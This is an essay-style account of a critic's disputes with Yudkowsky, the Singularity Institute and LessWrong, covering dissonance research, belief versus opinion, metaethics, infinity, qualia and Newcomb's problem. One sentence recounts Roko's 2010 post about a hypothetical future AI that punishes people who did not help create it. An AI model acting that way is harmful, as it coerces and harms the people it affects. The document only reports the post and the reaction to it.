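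This works for elections because they have results. Diamond's example serves his purpose poorly, since a Clinton victory is an event, not a theory, and researchers can investigate whether people answer polls honestly. His objection is stronger against assigning a probability to general relativity, because nobody can score that probability directly.

### The evidence on dissonance

Diamond's psychology depends on the version of dissonance theory held by Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues, in which thoughts conflict when they have opposite implications for what to do. He preferred it to the view of Elliot Aronson, whom he calls Scott, that dissonance comes from a conflict with one's good opinion of oneself. In Aronson's account, people in the 1959 experiment disliked the thought that they would deceive someone for only a dollar. Diamond replied in *Cognitive Dissonance: The Glue of the Mind*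 that this makes sense only if people think it more honourable to lie for a large sum than a small one, whereas the law punishes fraud more severely when the gain is greater.

Much of the evidence for dissonance comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Researchers had long thought that writers change their minds more if they feel free to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Most laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees, reminding some that they could refuse and simply telling others to write. A third group chose freely to write about something else.

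Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to students' views of the increase. The effect was −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.40 in the 1983 experiment that served as the model, which had only ten people in each group. Students who argued for the increase ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else, and they also felt more conflicted. But among students who had freely argued for the increase, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to it, which does not fit well with the theory that discomfort drives the change. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test this.

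Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer did change their views more after arguing for the increase. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that students with strong views may feel less free and also be less likely to change their minds. They agreed that the project had not disproved dissonance theory, but warned that researchers who explain away each failure risk making the theory impossible to refute.

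Festinger's most famous real-life case is also in question. In 1954, Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger and two colleagues reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when neither came, the group believed more firmly and began to recruit. Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) concludes that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. Diamond's opponents had trusted the book too. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post about Kelly's paper, points out that Yudkowsky used the book as a source for an essay on group beliefs.

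These results fit Diamond's preferred version better than theories that make free choice essential, because his version needs only a conflict between thoughts. But the remaining effect is small, and the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. None of these experiments tested whether an implausible scientific theory causes the same discomfort as arguing for higher fees. If it doesn't, Diamond's account of plausibility fails, but his argument about the polls doesn't depend on that account.

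### Belief and opinion

Several years earlier, Diamond had written a series of essays on how much weight people should give their own judgment. He distinguished a belief, which takes account of what other people think and guides action, from an opinion, which sets aside reliance on others. In *Pathologies of belief-opinion confusion* (2011) and the essay before it, he argued that groups need both. His example was the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror holds out against the other eleven and saves an innocent defendant. The juror had no reason to think himself wiser than the rest, so his belief should have moved towards theirs. But a jury can deliberate only if its members argue for their own opinions. In Diamond's reading, David Hume likewise held the opinion that causality is an illusion but believed in causality whenever he had something practical to do.

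Diamond thought that people who treat their opinions as beliefs become fanatics and people who treat their beliefs as opinions become conformists. He used this to reinterpret Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people agreed with a group that gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. He suggested that perhaps they agreed because they thought Asch wanted their considered belief, which rightly took account of the others' answers, and not because they were afraid to dissent. He proposed telling subjects to report only what they saw. Asch's results suggest that fear played a part, because far fewer people went along with the group when they could write their answers privately.

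Diamond's main economic example was the investment market. In *Belief–opinion confusion and the contradictions of capitalist investment markets* (2013), he argued that investors rely on past prices, which reflect other investors' judgments, so small random movements can grow into large swings. His remedy was a "fictional market" in which officials would direct state-owned capital according to their own opinions, without gaining or losing from the results. But investors already have a reason to think independently, since they beat the market only by knowing something the price doesn't reflect. Officials with nothing at stake would have less reason to look for such information.

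The rationalists had been arguing about the same problem. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Hanson concluded that persistent disagreement is usually a sign of irrationality, while Yudkowsky resisted the idea that people should routinely defer to those who disagree with them. Diamond's distinction allows a person to defer to others when acting while still arguing for their own view. Many rationalists now similarly advise keeping track of one's "independent impression" separately from one's all-things-considered view.

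Diamond misread Aumann's theorem as a rule that equals should average their beliefs. If two people start at 50 per cent and each reaches 80 per cent on independent evidence, they should end up at about 94 per cent when they combine what they know. Averaging makes more sense for jurors, who have all heard the same evidence.

He also applied averaging to science, writing in 2011 that rational belief is a weighted average of all the experts' beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with his later essay. A ranking doesn't show how far apart its members are, so it can't be averaged this way. Diamond relied on this distinction himself when he argued that prestige adds up and military rank doesn't. If physicists can average their confidence in a theory, that confidence must come in amounts, and he would need to explain why those amounts are not probabilities.

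## What did he dispute in Yudkowsky's arguments, the Singularity Institute and LessWrong?

In his surviving comments, mostly from 2012, Diamond questioned the Singularity Institute's credibility and attacked Yudkowsky's authority and prose. He wrote little about the Institute's research, and no known comment of his disputes its reasons for thinking superhuman AI is dangerous or examines its plans for Friendly AI. He argued more carefully about infinity and consciousness in essays he posted to LessWrong.

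### Was the Institute as rational as it claimed?

One of Karnofsky's complaints in May 2012 was that the Institute claimed to be exceptionally rational. In the discussion that followed, some readers admired Muehlhauser for being frank about how badly the Institute had been run, but Diamond, writing as srdiamond, was harsher. LessWrong's members liked to say that rationality means winning, and Diamond argued that by this standard an organisation can't blame its failures on weakness of will, since overcoming it is part of being rational. He wrote that the Institute "stands convicted of self-serving misrepresentation" and asked why anyone should believe it now.

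One reader replied that a group can be far more rational than most people and still do irrational things, because most people set a low standard. Another answered that people who are only half rational but think they are fully rational will fail badly through overconfidence. A third, who had worked with many charities, thought the Institute looked normal. Diamond had a fair point about trust, since the Institute was asking donors to rely on its judgment. But "misrepresentation" suggests dishonesty, and sincere overconfidence would explain the boasts just as well. Poor management is also very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

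Another reader said he would stop replying to srdiamond because he had "a very evident ax to grind". A user called metaphysicist, the name under which Diamond posted his essays, objected that Yudkowsky had an axe to grind too, and that his "chops trees of gold". The user argued that money probably biases people more than resentment does, and that neither motive should much affect how people treat an argument. This is the closest Diamond is known to have come to discussing the Institute's fundraising. The comment refers to srdiamond as though he were someone else, although the names suggest that both accounts were Diamond's.

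Karnofsky criticised the Institute's plan as well as its boasts. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument that an AI was Friendly, because nobody could test the theory before staking everything on it. He thought "tool" AI, which would display its answer as Google Maps displays a route, would be safer than an agent that acted on its answer. He also doubted that AI would make the sudden jump to general intelligence that the Institute's scenario depended on. He advised donors to withhold their money for now. Diamond offered nothing this specific, and his later argument against giving theories probabilities would make Karnofsky's 90 per cent meaningless too.

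### Morality, science and the Sequences

In another exchange that May, a reader asked Diamond for examples of what he called craziness in Yudkowsky's writing. His examples included Yudkowsky's claim to have solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Diamond had read a 7,000-word essay summing up the solution, which he interpreted as the view that morality is whatever a fully informed person's brain computes to be right.

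He objected that this requires evolution to have wired the same standard into everyone. It also leaves open a question the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous: whatever someone identifies with goodness, one can still ask whether it is good. Diamond said he might decide that his hardwired moral feelings were despicable leftovers from evolution and override them. A reader asked what he would override them with, "your spleen?" Diamond answered that he would use another part of his brain.

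Several readers told Diamond he had misunderstood, though few explained how. In Yudkowsky's account, "right" refers to a specific, very complicated standard, roughly what people would value if they knew more and thought longer, so a pill that made someone want to commit murder would not make murder right. The account allows a person to override a moral feeling after reflection, but it doesn't show that everyone would reach the same standard by reflecting. This objection mattered to the Institute because Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want on reflection. Diamond isn't known to have connected the objection to that proposal.

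Diamond also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that anyone who knowingly saves one life instead of two is as damned as a murderer. Diamond, who describes himself as an amoralist, called morality "a personalized tool, not a cosmic command line". A reader answered that if saving one life is better than saving none, saving two must be better than saving one. This is a good reason to save two, but it doesn't make someone who saves one comparable to a murderer.

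His third example was Yudkowsky's statement that science assumes people are too stupid and self-deceiving to "just use Solomonoff induction". This ideal method of prediction considers every computer program that could have produced the evidence and gives shorter programs more weight, halving a program's weight for each extra binary digit, or bit. Diamond thought Yudkowsky was calling scientific institutions unnecessary for people as clever as himself. Readers replied that Yudkowsky included himself among the self-deceiving and never claimed to perform Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly.

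Diamond then argued that no measure of simplicity is independent of language. He was right, and one reader admitted that Yudkowsky's essays didn't really deal with the problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, though changing languages can alter it by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. If a change of language makes one theory 20 bits longer and leaves its rival the same, the first theory's odds fall by a factor of about a million, but 20 observations that each favour it by two to one make up the loss. The choice of language can therefore decide which theory looks better when there is little evidence, but it matters much less once there is plenty.

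Readers also told Diamond to finish the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays, before criticising them. One reader replied that nobody has to read the whole Talmud to criticise it, and Diamond asked whether Yudkowsky had read even one book by each philosopher he dismissed. A reader pointed out that Diamond was now doing what he accused Yudkowsky of doing. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, only 23 per cent of respondents said they had read almost all of the Sequences. One of Yudkowsky's defenders guessed that half the people who read the essays on metaethics misunderstood them, which supports Diamond's complaint that they were unclear.

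Diamond also said that readers could safely dismiss the philosophy of "inept, verbose writers like Yudkowsky" because they wrote incompetently, and cited three of his own essays on writing and thought. A reader who went through them found only a handful of historical examples. His *"Plain talk" writing* (2011) also counts against him, because he argues there that short, plain sentences can hide the irrelevance of one point to the next. Difficult prose can likewise contain a good argument, so a critic has to check the reasoning in either case.

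He also said Yudkowsky had a narcissistic personality, partly because of an incident in 2010. A member called Roko had posted about a future AI that might punish people who failed to help create it, and Yudkowsky rebuked him angrily and deleted the post. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had been trying to protect people. Another, who had met Yudkowsky, found it hard to believe that such a playful man had written those comments. Diamond has a doctorate in psychology, but a few heated remarks online are poor evidence for a diagnosis.

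### Did LessWrong punish dissent?

LessWrong members vote comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Diamond heard that the site had copied the system from Reddit, and he found it strange that rationalists had given so little thought to something that shaped all their discussions. Members told him they kept it because it worked. He replied that if a badly designed system gave them the discussion they wanted, they must want the wrong thing, namely "the absence of any tests of ideology by fundamental dissent".

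By then he had called Yudkowsky an apostle and the "prophet of the Singularity God". He said he needed this language because readers treated his criticisms as minor when he stated them neutrally. They might vote the neutral comments up, he said, but the comments had little effect. He also thought that intelligent people were especially good at deceiving themselves, and that LessWrong's members used insults as an excuse to ignore what a critic said.

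Several readers told Diamond that he was obscuring valid points. One noted that the voting buttons came at the end of each comment, where he often put his most insulting line. This partly confirms his complaint, since it means that votes depended on tone as well as argument. But some members in the same discussion called the Sequences arrogant, rambling or short of evidence, so opinion on the site was divided. Karnofsky's critique is also a counterexample to the claim that only strong language gets attention. It was polite and far more damaging, and Muehlhauser conceded much of it before publication, although Karnofsky had the advantage of representing a respected charity evaluator.

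The appearance of Diamond's essays also irritated people. *Can infinite quantities exist?* used grey boxes, red emphasis and several fonts, and one reader thought it looked like the work of an "internet wingnut at his coming out party". Someone moved the post to the site's Discussion section. Another reader listed six faults in the layout and warned Diamond that he was making himself harder to understand. Diamond argued that red was more legible than bold type and wondered whether people disliked colour for reasons of status.

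### Can there be infinitely many things?

In that essay, Diamond wrote that Yudkowsky's "infinite-sets atheism" had first attracted him to LessWrong, and that he had "waited patiently to discover its rationale". He was therefore arguing for a conclusion he thought Yudkowsky shared. He accepted that the mathematics of infinity is consistent, but denied that infinitely many real things, such as stars or universes, could exist.

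In his first argument, Diamond imagines infinitely many points that are distinct but have no properties that distinguish them. Adding another point leaves their number at the same infinity, and nothing identifies the added point, so he concludes that the collections before and after are indistinguishable. He holds that indistinguishable collections of real things must be identical, yet these are not, because one has an extra member. He thinks this contradiction shows that the infinite collection was impossible. The contradiction doesn't arise with seven points, because adding an eighth changes their number.

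A reader answered that the two collections do differ, because the old one is only part of the new one. Diamond insisted that the number of such points is all anyone can know about them. The reader had also asked whether the argument would rule out finite collections, and it would. If one of seven points vanishes and another appears, nothing distinguishes the new seven from the old by Diamond's standard, but they are not the same seven. Since the contradiction arises without infinity, it must come from his assumptions about difference and identity.

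His second argument is about probability. In an infinite universe, people might roll infinitely many dice. Infinitely many rolls would come up one, and infinitely many would come up something else. The two infinities are the same size, so counting them can't show that a one has a probability of one in six. Diamond thought that if infinitely many rolls really existed, their relative frequency ought to equal the probability, so he concluded that they could not exist.

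Several readers said Diamond had mishandled limits. Someone calculating how often a die lands on one divides the number of ones by the number of rolls so far, then asks what that fraction approaches as the rolls continue. The fraction can settle at one in six even though both numbers grow forever. Diamond replied that this doesn't help if all the rolls already exist. The difficulty is real, because the answer depends on the order in which someone counts the rolls, and rolls scattered across an infinite universe have no obvious order. Someone who alternated between counting a one and counting a different number would never run out of either and would get a frequency of one half. But this shows only that counting can't always supply a probability, not that an infinite universe is impossible.

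Other readers asked what Diamond meant by "exist", and one told him to rewrite the essay without the word, a common LessWrong technique for exposing confusion. Diamond thought the idea of existence was clear and that philosophers disagreed only about how to analyse it. Another reader's objection was that mathematicians can prove infinite sets exist if they assume an axiom to that effect, and that there was nothing more to know. But Diamond was asking about stars, and the axiom settles only the mathematical question.

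A reader commenting on Diamond's blog post *19.0. Can infinite quantities exist?* (2013) objected that there are more real numbers than possible descriptions, so most numbers have no description of their own. The reader added that no property distinguishes two such numbers. This is wrong, because some fraction always lies between them, and only one of the two is smaller than that fraction. Diamond replied that he was writing about existing things, not mathematical objects.

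He later decided that his best argument was the one in *Infinitesimals*. An infinitesimal is a quantity greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Diamond considers what proportion of the quarks in an infinite universe one galaxy would contain. He says the proportion can't be an ordinary positive number, because enough galaxies would then add up to more than the whole, and it can't be zero, because even infinitely many zeros add up to zero. He concludes that it must be infinitesimal. But he thinks a real infinitesimal would be indistinguishable from zero, so he rejects both real infinitesimals and an infinite universe. He assumes, however, that each galaxy must have a definite share of an infinite total. One can reject that assumption and still accept infinitely many galaxies, just as one can accept that there are infinitely many whole numbers while denying that there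 is a fair way to pick one at random.

He illustrated the idea to a reader with 0.999…, which he called infinitesimally smaller than 1. In ordinary arithmetic it equals 1, because ten times the number is 9.999…, and subtracting the number leaves 9. Nine times the number is therefore 9, so the number is 1.

From this, Diamond concluded that the universe expands and contracts forever. He argued that if every cycle is exactly alike, nothing distinguishes one from another, so there is only one cycle and no infinity. The model requires strict determinism, because any random event would make the cycles differ. The reader who had asked about infinitesimals pointed out that astronomers see the universe's expansion speeding up. Diamond left physicists to decide how much weight to give his argument.

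### Is raw experience an illusion?

In August 2012, Diamond asked LessWrong whether dogs are conscious. In *The supposedly hard problem of consciousness and the nonexistence of sense data*, he answered that not even people have qualia, or raw experiences. He argued that one must be able to describe something before explaining it. But someone looking at a brown cow can describe the experience only as "brown", the word for the cow's colour, which leaves out the quality that needs explaining. He concluded that no scientific theory could explain qualia and that it makes more sense to treat them as an illusion. People's certainty that they have qualia didn't persuade him, because nobody can check it.

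One reader suggested looking at an apple while walking towards it. The experience contains more and more red, but the apple doesn't seem to get redder, so people can describe an experience in words that don't describe the object. Another reader pointed out that "pain" is a word for an effect, not the sharp or hot thing that causes it. Diamond told the first reader that he had confused the problem of raw experience with the easier problem of how people recognise their own mental states.

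A reader raised a more damaging objection to Diamond's second essay on LessWrong. Diamond had taken the lack of words for raw experience, or qualia, as a sign that there was nothing to describe. But he also accepted Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a private language for their own sensations. The reader pointed out that if such a language is impossible, people would lack the words whether or not they had the experiences. The missing vocabulary therefore can't be evidence against qualia.

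Readers of the second essay also complained that he had explained the problem away. LessWrong's preferred method, which Yudkowsky had taught, was to "dissolve" a philosophical question by explaining what in the mind makes people ask it. By that standard, proving that a concept is incoherent was not enough. One reader asked why so many people believe in qualia, and describe them so similarly, if nobody has them.

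Diamond offered an answer in the August essay, suggesting that the illusion evolved because it encouraged early humans to think with mental models. People already knew that they could learn about one object by handling a similar one, and believing in inner objects let them do the same in their heads. He gave no evidence for this, and even if it is true, it explains why the belief was useful, not how a brain produces it. One of his critics gave a better explanation, pointing out that thinking about neurons never puts anyone in the state of seeing red, so an account of the brain would seem to leave redness out even if redness were nothing but brain activity.

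That critic thought only empirical work could settle what words like "qualia" refer to. Diamond called this a "revisionist version of Yudkowskyism". He recalled Yudkowsky describing science as just a way of proving things thoroughly enough to convince "every moron", and he cited the ancient Greeks' rejection of infinity as something reason could establish without experiments. Three months earlier, he had attacked Yudkowsky for thinking that clever people could do without the institution of science. He also wrote that he was no more than 85 or 90 per cent sure of his conclusions, though in his 2017 essay he would deny that any theory could be given such a figure.

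### Does Newcomb's problem need a perfect predictor?

In *Another refutation of compatibilism*, Diamond argues that Newcomb's problem is incoherent because its predictor is infallible, but the problem works almost as well with a fallible one. His argument is only indirectly a dispute with the rationalists, whom he doesn't mention.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. A player who takes only the opaque box can expect $1,000,000 × p. A player who takes both can expect $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p), because the million is there only if the predictor was wrong. The first amount is larger whenever p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $600,000 on average, and people who take both get $401,000.

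People who favour taking both boxes reject this calculation because the choice can't change what is already in the box. The disagreement is therefore just as strong when the predictor is only 60 per cent accurate and players often choose against the prediction, so it can't arise from the predictor being infallible.

Diamond noticed part of this difficulty himself. He asked why choice should be possible when prediction is almost complete but impossible when it is complete. His answer was that people never act voluntarily. A simpler explanation is that a prediction doesn't take away a choice. If a customer always orders tea, the waiter can easily predict the order, but the waiter's knowledge doesn't stop the customer from ordering coffee.
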